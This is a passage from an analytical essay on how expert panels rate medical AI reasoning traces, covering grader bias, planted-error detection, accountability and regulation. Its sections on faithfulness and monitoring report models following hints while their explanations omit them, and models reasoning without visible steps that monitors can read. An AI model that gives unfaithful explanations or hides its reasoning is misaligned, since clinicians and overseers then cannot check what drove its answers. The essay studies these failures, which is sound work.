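In Arawjo's simulations, a grader was worth using if *ρ²* was at least 0.4 and too poor to help if *ρ²* was below 0.2. Arawjo recommends 30 or more expert verdicts for each system and treats 15 as the minimum.

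The traces that experts rate have to be a random sample, because the correction will be wrong if experts check only the traces that look suspicious. Choosing each new trace based on earlier verdicts also breaks the assumptions of most versions of PPI, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow it. Researchers must also keep the expert-rated traces separate from any they use to improve the grader's instructions, or the grader will look better than it is.

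The correction is still needed when a grader agrees well with experts. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A grader with little random error can make a small bias in favour of one system look like a significant difference. With pass/fail verdicts, the risk fell as kappa rose, but one simulated grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

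Arawjo also simulated a grader biased toward longer answers and used it to test instructions that made an AI system write more plainly. The grader's agreement with human scores was 0.83. Its uncorrected scores showed no benefit from the instructions, with a difference of −0.08 on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human-rated items per version, the difference was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The plainer answers were better but shorter, so the grader's bias had hidden the improvement.

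PPI estimates the verdicts the panel would have given if it had judged every trace. If the experts miss a type of error, the corrected rate won't reflect it either. The standard interval also treats the expert verdicts as exact, so it doesn't include variation between panels.

The correction also saves only a limited amount of expert work. With a *ρ²* of 0.4 and a pool of 1,000 traces, 35 expert verdicts give about the same precision as 57 without the correction. Matching the 400 verdicts per system needed for CARE's gap would still take about 250 expert verdicts per system, even if a grader with the same *ρ²* had judged 5,000 traces.

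## What a passing verdict misses

More cases and more raters make a pass rate more precise, but they don't correct a mistake most raters make. Raters also can't see how a system arrived at its answer. They can check that every statement in a trace is true, but something the trace never mentions may have produced the answer.

### Why experts accept flawed traces

Raters may be too lenient with the steps when they know the answer is right. Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion belief bias. This bias could have affected CARE's results, since all 35 cases had correct answers. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups of raters the same flawed steps, followed by the right answer for one group and a wrong answer for the other.

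Fluent writing may have a similar effect, because language models write false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Long traces and short deadlines leave less attention for each step. Suppose a rater catches 90% of the flaws in the steps she reads closely, but has time to read only half the steps that way and notices nothing in the rest. She will catch about 45% of the flaws, even though she knows enough to catch twice as many. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check.

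The clearest experiment on experts concerns wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists also saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

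| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Trace raters may do better because their job is to criticize the text and they can inspect an argument. The experiment also doesn't show how experts treat bad steps that lead to a right answer.

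Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably protect people from its bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed each case again after seeing a model's response, and a third time after seeing its chain of thought. When the response was biased, their second answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse, and the chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The odds ratio on the third attempt was 54, with a confidence interval from 7 to 6,921, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An unchanged answer also doesn't necessarily mean the model misled the physician. Physicians tended to rate biased responses neutral or negative, so they may have noticed problems that their diagnoses didn't show.

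*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that AI explanations in general don't consistently reduce people's deference to AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both the benefit and the danger in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

Physicians can be good at finding errors when that is their task. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared them with language models at finding mistakes in clinical notes. The physicians consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies that the models often missed, such as a treatment recommendation that conflicted with earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. They also rarely flagged the wrong sentence, whereas the models often did.

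Flaws may become harder to notice as systems improve. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had 37 physicians evaluate case analyses by language models and by other physicians. The physicians' impression of a model's ability rose with its scores on standard tests, but the increases shrank as scores got higher. The later gains may matter little in clinical work, or physicians may have trouble seeing them. If physicians can't see them, a panel will struggle to rank two strong systems even when one reasons better.

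### Planted errors and the flaw detection rate

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a panel misses by planting errors. They take traces that experts have established as sound, insert an error into a copy of each, and mix these copies with the other traces. The flaw detection rate is the share of flawed traces that the raters fail. Researchers also need to measure how often the raters pass sound traces, because a rater who fails everything has a perfect detection rate.

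*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 language models on such pairs, using four sets of notes in three languages. Each pair contains a clinical note with an error and a version without it, so a model has to flag one and clear the other. Some models tended to flag notes in one language and clear them in another, whatever the notes contained, and standard performance measures hid this tendency.

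The same design works for people. Suppose a panel judges 40 pairs of traces, with the two versions in each pair kept well apart in the rating order:

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fail the flawed trace, pass the sound one | 22 |
| Pass both | 16 |
| Fail both | 2 |
| Pass the flawed trace, fail the sound one | 0 |

The raters rejected 24 of the 40 flawed traces (60%) and passed 38 of the 40 sound ones (95%).

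These two rates make it possible to correct the pass rate. Let *t* be the true share of sound traces, *a* the acceptance rate for sound traces and *d* the flaw detection rate. The observed pass rate includes the sound traces that raters accept and the flawed ones that they miss:

$$\text{observed} = t\,a + (1-t)(1-d)$$

Solving for *t* gives:

$$t = \frac{\text{observed} - (1-d)}{a + d - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from the discussion of automated graders, applied here to people. CARE's observed pass rate with GPT-5 was about 82%. If the raters accepted 95% of sound traces, the true rate would depend on their detection rate as follows:

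| Flaws caught | True share of sound traces |
|---|---|
| 40% | 63% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 77% | 82% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 86% |

With a detection rate of 60%, 1,000 traces would include about 764 sound ones, of which 726 pass, and 236 flawed ones, of which 94 pass, for a total of 820 passes. At 90%, the true share of sound traces is higher than the observed pass rate because the raters wrongly reject more traces than they wrongly pass. Nobody measured the detection rate of CARE's raters, so any of these rows could be right.

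The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the illustrative calculation for 35 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 92% for the observed rate and about 50% to 94% after correction with a detection rate of exactly 60%. The detection rate is also uncertain, because catching 24 of 40 planted flaws is compatible with a true rate from 45% to 74%. That uncertainty alone would put the share of sound traces between 67% and 81%. If *a* and *d* add up to 1, the raters pass flawed traces as often as sound ones, and no correction can recover the true rate.

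Missed flaws usually make the gap between two systems look smaller. If raters accepted 95% of sound traces and caught 60% of flawed ones for both versions of CARE, the observed gap of 8.2 points would mean a true gap of about 15 points. But the detection rate may differ between systems. Suppose 75% of the traces from both versions were sound, and raters caught 56% of the flawed traces from GPT-5 and 89% of those from GPT-4o. The pass rates would then be about 82% and 74%, close to the published figures, even though GPT-5's only advantage would be that its mistakes were harder to spot. Researchers therefore need to plant errors in both systems' traces to measure the detection rate for each.

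The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. Suppose raters catch 90% of planted factual errors but only 30% of planted misreadings of an image. If researchers plant equal numbers of each, raters will catch 60% overall. But if misreadings make up four fifths of the system's real flaws, raters will catch only 42% of them all, and an observed pass rate of 82% corresponds to a true rate of about 65%. An uneven mix like this is realistic, because Jin and colleagues' physicians found more flaws in GPT-4V's image descriptions than in its reasoning or its medical knowledge.

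Planting too many errors can also distort the result. Raters who keep finding obvious mistakes will probably look harder than usual, so the measured detection rate will overstate how often they catch errors in ordinary use. Researchers can tell raters that some traces contain errors without revealing how many. They also have to apply the same pass rule to the planted traces as to the others. If a trace passes by majority vote, for example, the relevant detection rate is how often the majority catches the error, not how often the average rater does.

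### True statements that did not produce the answer

A trace has factual grounding if each statement in it is true and supported by the case, the image or a cited source. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Its text is only evidence of that process, and can be poor evidence.

The notes for the 34-year-old woman with chest pain might also say that her family doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism. A model could write that her pulse is fast, her oxygen is low, her chest X-ray is normal and her contraceptive pill raises the risk of clots, so an embolism is likely and she needs an urgent scan. Every statement is true, and the case supports the conclusion.

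Suppose researchers delete the family doctor's remark and the model answers "panic attack" instead. When they restore the remark and delete the pill, the pulse and the oxygen level, the model still answers "pulmonary embolism". The remark produced the answer, although the trace never mentions it. A rater would be correct to pass this trace for factual grounding. Researchers have to change the case and run the model again to discover that the trace is unfaithful, which a rater with one finished trace can't do.

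The same problem can occur with images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models two cases of back pain in which the written history contradicted the scan. The models tended to describe findings that matched the history, which the team call "textual masking". Two cases are too few to show how common this is. A radiologist could catch the fault in those cases because the descriptions were wrong. But when the history and the scan agree, a model with the same habit will describe the scan correctly without having relied on it, and a radiologist will see nothing wrong.

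CARE's raters could check whether a marked region covered the right part of an image, but not whether the answering model had used it. Researchers could test this by marking the wrong region and seeing whether the answer changed.

### Tests of three commercial models

Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could give unfaithful explanations, which did not mention that the position of the answer options had influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues later used hints to test whether newer reasoning models disclosed what had influenced them (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

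In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to medicine. They used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

In one test, three models each answered questions and gave up to five reasoning steps per answer. Every step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The team then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again, counting a step as causal if the answer changed. Only about 10% of the steps were causal by this measure, with similar rates for all three models.

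This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. The team removed evidence from the question rather than steps from the trace, and exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. One question describes a baby boy with silver hair, recurrent bacterial infections and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. When the team masked "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. A model that relied on every clue it cited could easily give the same answer after one was masked.

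Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, because it misses how steps work together. They also accept that the word "REDACTED" may itself affect a model by making the question look unusual. They cite an earlier study in which this kind of masking did little harm, but recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder. They describe their result as likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof.

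They also report that masking helped the models more often than it hurt them, which is misleading because overall accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude. When a model's original answer was wrong, masking a step made it right 14% to 31% of the time, and when the original answer was right, masking made it wrong only 5% to 11% of the time. But the models had answered just 8 to 14 questions wrongly, so the higher percentages apply to very few answers.

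A second test used the position of the answers, as Turpin and colleagues had done. The team showed each model three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question whose right answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Newer models may resist this influence better, or the exam questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

Hints had a much larger effect. The team added a line to each question that named one option as correct, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

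| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it, so openness did not make its answers more reliable.

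The runs with correct hints are more relevant to studies that rate only right answers. Accuracy rose to 99% or 100%, and between 9% and 14% of each model's answers changed. The team used software to search the 300 explanations for mentions of the hint and found none. Roughly one right answer in ten therefore depended on a hint that the explanation left out. If the medical statements in those explanations were true, raters would have had no reason to fail them.

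The search software looked for set phrases, so it could have missed subtle references to a hint, although its results matched manual checks of a sample. The explanations were very short and don't show whether a model considered the hint in any longer reasoning before it answered. Afolabi and colleagues add that models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow an explicit hint. Still, a clinician reading such an explanation would want to know that the diagnosis came from a suggestion in the notes.

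### What the five physicians judged

The study also included a human evaluation, but of different material. The team had each model write a short reply to each of 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask medical questions. Five licensed physicians rated all 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. They scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, and flagged hallucinated facts and "silent error corrections", a term that normally means mistakes a model fixes later in its reasoning without acknowledging them.

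The physicians flagged a hallucinated fact in one of 450 ratings and a silent correction in eight. The replies were concise advice with no numbered steps, which left little room for a silent correction. The physicians never saw the explanations from the masking or hint tests, so their ratings can't show whether a physician would notice an unfaithful trace. The low number of flags also doesn't contradict the results of those tests.

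Few replies were flagged for hallucination, but the physicians still scored the models differently for medical accuracy, giving ChatGPT an average of 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The models' scores for logical consistency were nearly identical, between 4.02 and 4.10. Ten people without medical training gave all three models favourable scores for trustworthiness, with little difference between them. This is consistent with the worry about fluent writing, because the differences in accuracy barely showed in the scores for logic and trustworthiness. But the study did not vary the writing style while keeping the content the same, so it can't isolate the effect of fluency.

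Other panels have reported more hallucinations. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. One response mentioned a feature of the heart muscle that the MRI findings did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist can check such a claim against the patient's results, whereas the physicians who read forum posts had much less to check against, which may explain part of the difference. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked.

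*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* found that hallucinated information was rare in full reasoning traces. But the study relied mainly on a language model to find errors, and, as with the human panels, nobody planted hallucinations to measure how many the grader would miss.

### Reasoning that users never see

By late 2026, the most capable models could solve hard problems without writing out any steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with mathematics problems. According to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without visible working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take such a student about six minutes.

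AISI studies this because developers use written reasoning to monitor AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from pre-release tests of models.

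Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without written steps if their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers consider these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

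A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still use them, but raters have less reason to assume that the steps were necessary. Many medical exam questions take a person only a minute or two, so a model that can do mathematics that takes a person 40 minutes, without visible working, could plausibly answer them first and write the explanation afterwards. The mathematics results don't establish this, because the tests did not include medical questions, which depend more on knowledge.

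OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can still be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The reasoning may reveal a bad plan even if it omits other influences on the model's behaviour.

But raters can't benefit from reasoning that the developer withholds. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, produced a trace that users could not see directly, according to the online notes *OpenAI o1*. Some products show a summary instead, which can leave out a false step or a mention of a hint and can introduce mistakes of its own. If raters see only the summary, the pass rate describes the summary and not the model's full reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* examined trace errors only for the 17 of its 32 models that had full thinking traces.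 Researchers should report whether raters saw the complete trace, a summary or an explanation that the model wrote after answering.

### When a checkable argument is enough

One reply to these concerns is that a sound argument is useful wherever it came from. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, a doctor who reads that a patient has low oxygen, a normal X-ray and a risk factor for clots can confirm each fact and decide whether to order a scan. If the argument is good, it doesn't matter to this patient that the model actually based its answer on the family doctor's remark. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* lists helping physicians understand and verify a suggested diagnosis as a benefit of written explanations.

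The reply works when the reader has the evidence, knowledge and time to check the argument, and when the argument is strong enough to support the conclusion on its own. Arguments in medicine often aren't that strong, because many findings fit several diagnoses. A model can write a plausible case for more than one of them and leave out the evidence against its choice. The reader then has to look for missing evidence as well as check what is there, which may take almost as long as working through the case without the model.

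The reply is also limited to the case at hand. A good argument for one diagnosis doesn't show how the system will behave with the next patient, which depends on what drives its answers. In the hint tests, a model could give a right answer and a reasonable explanation after a correct hint, then follow a wrong hint to the wrong answer on the same question. A rater who saw only the first explanation would have no warning of this. If a panel is meant to predict how a system will perform, researchers need to change the inputs and observe the answers, as well as ask people to read the traces.

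## What a small panel can and cannot show about accountability

Du and colleagues present CARE's pass rate as evidence of "clinical accountability". Whether the pass rate is such evidence depends on what accountability means. Researchers in law and public administration defined the term long before anyone applied it to reasoning traces.

### Who answers to whom

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public institutions in the European Union, but the definition also fits a hospital. Suppose a doctor follows the advice in the invented chest-pain trace and sends the patient home, where she collapses. Several parties might have to answer for different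 things:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | A professional tribunal | Discharging a patient with low oxygen | Retraining, loss of licence |
| The hospital | Health inspectors | Choosing the AI system and training staff to use it | An order to change its practice |
| The developer | A medical-device regulator | Testing the system and describing its limits | Withdrawal of the product |

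Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because a forum may conclude that the actor did nothing wrong. Consequences can also be informal, such as damage to a reputation.

An explanation is only one part of this relationship. A doctor who explains a decision to a friend hasn't accounted for it in Bovens's sense, because the friend has no role in judging it. Transparency isn't enough either, because a hospital could publish every trace its AI system produces without anyone in particular having to examine them. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it can give a forum the information it needs.

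Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It means the law can make someone pay compensation or face a penalty, usually through a court. Courts are one of at least five types of forum that Bovens describes, along with political, administrative, professional and social ones. A tribunal can question a doctor even if no court awards damages. In some legal systems, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

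Du and colleagues use "accountability" more loosely. They write that reasoning supported by visual evidence gives "much better accountability for the answer", which is closer to what most people would call traceability. Bovens warns that people often use "accountability" as a general term of praise, which makes it hard to tell whether a given arrangement provides any. If Du and colleagues mean only that a reader can see which image regions the system marked, their claim is modest and the design supports it, but the phrase "clinical accountability" suggests much more than that.

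### From a pass rate to accountability

To get from CARE's pass rate to accountability in Bovens's sense, an argument would need roughly these steps:

1. Raters judged the traces sound.
2. So the traces are sound.
3. So clinicians can check them in practice.
4. So a patient, hospital or regulator can hold someone to answer for the decision.

The starting point is true of most of the verdicts on CARE. Readers could judge how much weight to put on it if they had the full grid of verdicts and each rater's qualifications.

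Raters' approval doesn't show that traces are sound if the raters miss flaws. Planting errors in some traces would help show whether raters catch them, but nobody ran this test with CARE's raters. Even a sound trace may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

A trace can be sound but hard to check, because soundness is a property of the text and checking is something clinicians do. For example, a correct trace might rely on a faint shadow that only a radiologist would recognize. A false trace can be easy to check if it mentions a swollen calf that isn't in the notes. Patients are safer when clinicians notice that a particular answer is wrong, but all of CARE's rated cases had correct answers.

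CARE's average accuracy of 77.5% implies about 225 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If these misled clinicians as often as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, very experienced clinicians would miss about 123 of the errors and inexperienced ones about 180. Reading mammograms is a different task, so these numbers aren't a forecast. But clinicians' ability to catch errors could matter more to patients than a few percentage points in the pass rate.

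Time also matters. In Du and colleagues' speed test, CARE took an average of about 44 seconds per question with GPT-5 as coordinator, while the version without a coordinator took seven. A clinician would still have to read the trace and inspect the image. To find out whether the trace helps clinicians judge answers, researchers would need to give them a mix of right and wrong answers at the pace of ordinary work. They could count how many wrong answers the clinicians accept and how many right ones they reject, with and without the trace.

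Even perfect checking wouldn't determine who has to answer for a decision. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. CARE would have this problem in a hospital. Du and colleagues trained its specialist models, starting from models that other groups had built, and its coordinator belongs to OpenAI. The hospital would decide where to use the system, and a doctor would act on its answer.

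The trace could help an investigator find the fault, for example by showing that the system marked the wrong organ, or marked the right one and then misdescribed it. But knowing which component failed doesn't settle whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor must answer for it. Bovens describes several ways to assign responsibility: to the organization as a whole, to the person at the top, to any member, or to each individual according to their contribution. The last is typical of disciplinary tribunals for doctors. Laws, contracts and hospital policies determine which approach applies, so a rating study can't settle that question.

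Accountability also doesn't depend on sound traces. A hospital could use a system that gives no reasons and still have to justify that choice to inspectors, perhaps with results from a trial. Showing the reasoning might shift blame onto doctors. A tribunal could ask why a doctor missed an error that was on the screen, even if the hospital had allowed only a minute to read the trace.

In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic propose more direct measures. Hospitals would require a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions, and auditors could inspect records of how a system evaluates its own performance. The paper is an opinion article and does not test whether these measures work, but they address who decides and what an investigator could later examine.

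### The objection that explanations reassure too much

A trace could also make clinicians too trusting. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient. One of their main targets is the heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A bright patch over the lung doesn't show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to an irrelevant texture in the same place. Doctors may assume that the model relied on the same signs they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating a system's performance as a better basis for trust.

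One answer is that a written trace contains claims a doctor can check, such as "the X-ray is normal". CARE's marked regions also differ from heat maps because the answering model receives them as input. But the model may not have used them, so this answers only part of the objection.

Another answer is that validation gives only an average. A doctor who knows that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell whether this patient is in the other 20%. An explanation could help, but only if it leads doctors to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In an invented trial with 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, the results might be:

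| | Answer alone | Answer with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 640 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 760 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |

The traces improve the doctors' decisions overall, but the doctors also accept 50% more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than ignoring a right one, patients could be worse off. Reporting only the overall improvement would hide this risk.

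Traces are also useful after the event, when an investigator has hours to examine one case. Ghassemi and colleagues themselves accept that explanation methods can help people audit systems and find faults. The objection therefore applies most strongly to using traces to reassure a busy doctor, and much less to keeping them as records.

### What nine raters and 35 cases can establish

A small panel can show that a kind of flaw occurs. If a rater finds that a system invented a symptom, and others confirm it, a single trace is enough to prove that the system can do this. A panel of 35 cases will probably encounter common flaws but miss rare ones:

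| Share of traces with the flaw | Chance that at least one of 35 has it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

These figures assume that the cases are a random sample and that the raters recognize the flaw when it appears. Finding no flaws is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a failure rate of about 8% could still produce 35 clean traces.

Small panels are also good for purposes that don't require a precise pass rate. They can test the rating task by showing whether raters understand the question, how long a trace takes to read, and which cases cause disagreement. Raters' comments can also help researchers decide which failures to study next. For example, if several raters object to how a system describes images, a larger study can include more difficult images and ask about them separately.

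A panel can also detect large differences between systems on the cases it rates, if the comparison is fair. CARE's gap of 8.2 points is too small to detect with 35 cases, unless the raters' verdicts on the same trace were almost unrelated.

A small panel can't show how often a system will produce flawed reasoning in clinical use. Du and colleagues drew their cases from public test sets, while a hospital would have its own mix of patients, scanners and questions. A small panel also can't rule out rare harms. If one trace in 1,000 contained dangerous advice, a sample of 35 would probably include none, but a hospital that used the system 100 times a day would get such advice about once every ten days.

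### The case for starting small

Small panels are fast and cheap, put no patients at risk, and can answer an important question if researchers design them carefully. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes a study led by researchers at Harvard and Stanford that compared a model in OpenAI's o1 series with physicians. In one part of the study, which used the cases of 76 patients from a Boston emergency room, two doctors judged the assessments of each case without knowing whether the model or an attending physician had written them.

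The model matched or outperformed the physicians at all three stages studied: arrival, first contact with a physician, and admission. Its lead was largest at arrival, when the least information was available. Many earlier tests used tidied-up cases or exam questions, which can make models look better than they are. This study addressed that concern, even with two raters, because it used real, unstructured health records.

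Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the study validated the model's diagnostic performance but did not show that deploying it would improve patient care. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, which is different from naming the disease. The researchers called for trials in real clinical settings.

Defenders of small panels can also argue that large trials are too slow. By June 2026, when Narang's article appeared, newer models had replaced the one in the study. If researchers had to complete a clinical trial before publishing anything, they might only have evidence about obsolete systems.

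But small studies go out of date just as quickly, because a pass rate for one version of a system may not apply to the next. Hospitals that expect frequent updates need to keep checking a system's performance after they start using it. Speed is a good reason to run a small panel first and publish the result, but not to treat that result as a substitute for later studies.

### What regulators ask for

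US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
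- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

CARE analyses images, so it fails the first condition and wouldn't be exempt even if its reasoning traces met the last one. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against, for example, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary and diagnosis for a professional to review. If the same software also analyses the image, it remains subject to FDA oversight, however clear its explanations are.

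Independent review also requires more than a trace. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that professionals be shown the relevant facts about the patient and told which are missing. A trace can include those facts, but a doctor normally can't learn from it that the developer tested the system on very few similar patients.

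The FDA excludes urgent decisions from this exemption because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Software that advised on whether the woman with chest pain needed an immediate scan would probably not qualify for that reason. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations as intended. CARE's raters judged traces, but the study did not test how well the raters could use them to make decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers which products count as devices, not who is accountable for a mistake.

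The EU's AI Act addresses responsibility more directly through its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

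These duties meet part of Bovens's definition, because they require an organization to give identifiable people a role and the power to act. A pass rate can't show that a hospital has done this. Oversight is also only one safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act has separate requirements, such as those for record-keeping, accuracy and risk management, and that oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain despite them.

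The European Union's high-risk AI rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Cooley reports that a 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, confirms that AI-enabled medical devices remain covered. But the amendment allows the European Commission to limit specific duties, including those on oversight, where product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so the exact duties for a future medical system like CARE are still uncertain.

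### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose. Disclosure makes the weaknesses in evidence easier to see, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study it covers, and the rest depend on the design and task.

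Many studies do not fully follow reporting guidelines. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, used the TRIPOD-LLM guideline to assess their reporting. Most of the studies described their background and aims adequately, but many omitted details of the data, models or prompts. Few discussed how anyone would use the models in practice.

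*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, which assesses the risk of bias in studies of medical question-answering, focuses more on the raters. Researchers should choose raters who have the expertise to judge each property and reflect the system's intended use. A physician can assess accuracy, for instance, but may not judge empathy as a patient would. The description of CARE's nine raters is too vague to show whether they met this standard.

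DECIDE-AI covers a later stage, when clinicians first use a system in live care on a small scale. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended users and where the system is meant to fit in patient care, and report on safety and how people interact with the system. The guideline treats users as participants in the study because researchers need to evaluate their behaviour too.

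DECIDE-AI shows that small studies have a recognized place in medical research, but a small study of doctors using a system provides different evidence from a small panel reading its traces. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that researchers should record from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, even before establishing its accuracy.

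A trace-rating panel can contribute something to each of these requirements:

| Requirement | Useful contribution from a panel | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: independent review | Examples of reasoning that readers find unclear | Tests with intended users, and validation results |
| EU AI Act: human oversight | Examples of errors for training staff | Proof that staff can detect errors and override the system |
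| TRIPOD-LLM: complete reporting | A documented evaluation | Full details of the data, model and methods |
| DECIDE-AI: early live evaluation | A list of failures to watch for | Observation of clinicians using the system |

### A claim that fits CARE's evidence

The strongest version of Du and colleagues' conclusion that their evidence supports would be something like this:

CARE displays image regions and reasoning steps that accompany an answer and that a reader can inspect. In a preliminary evaluation of 35 correctly answered cases, nine raters with training related to medicine or imaging gave its traces a pass rate of 82.14% with GPT-5 as coordinator and 73.94% with GPT-4o. The published data are not enough to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. The evaluation did not test whether clinicians can detect CARE's errors, or address who would be accountable for decisions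 based on its advice.

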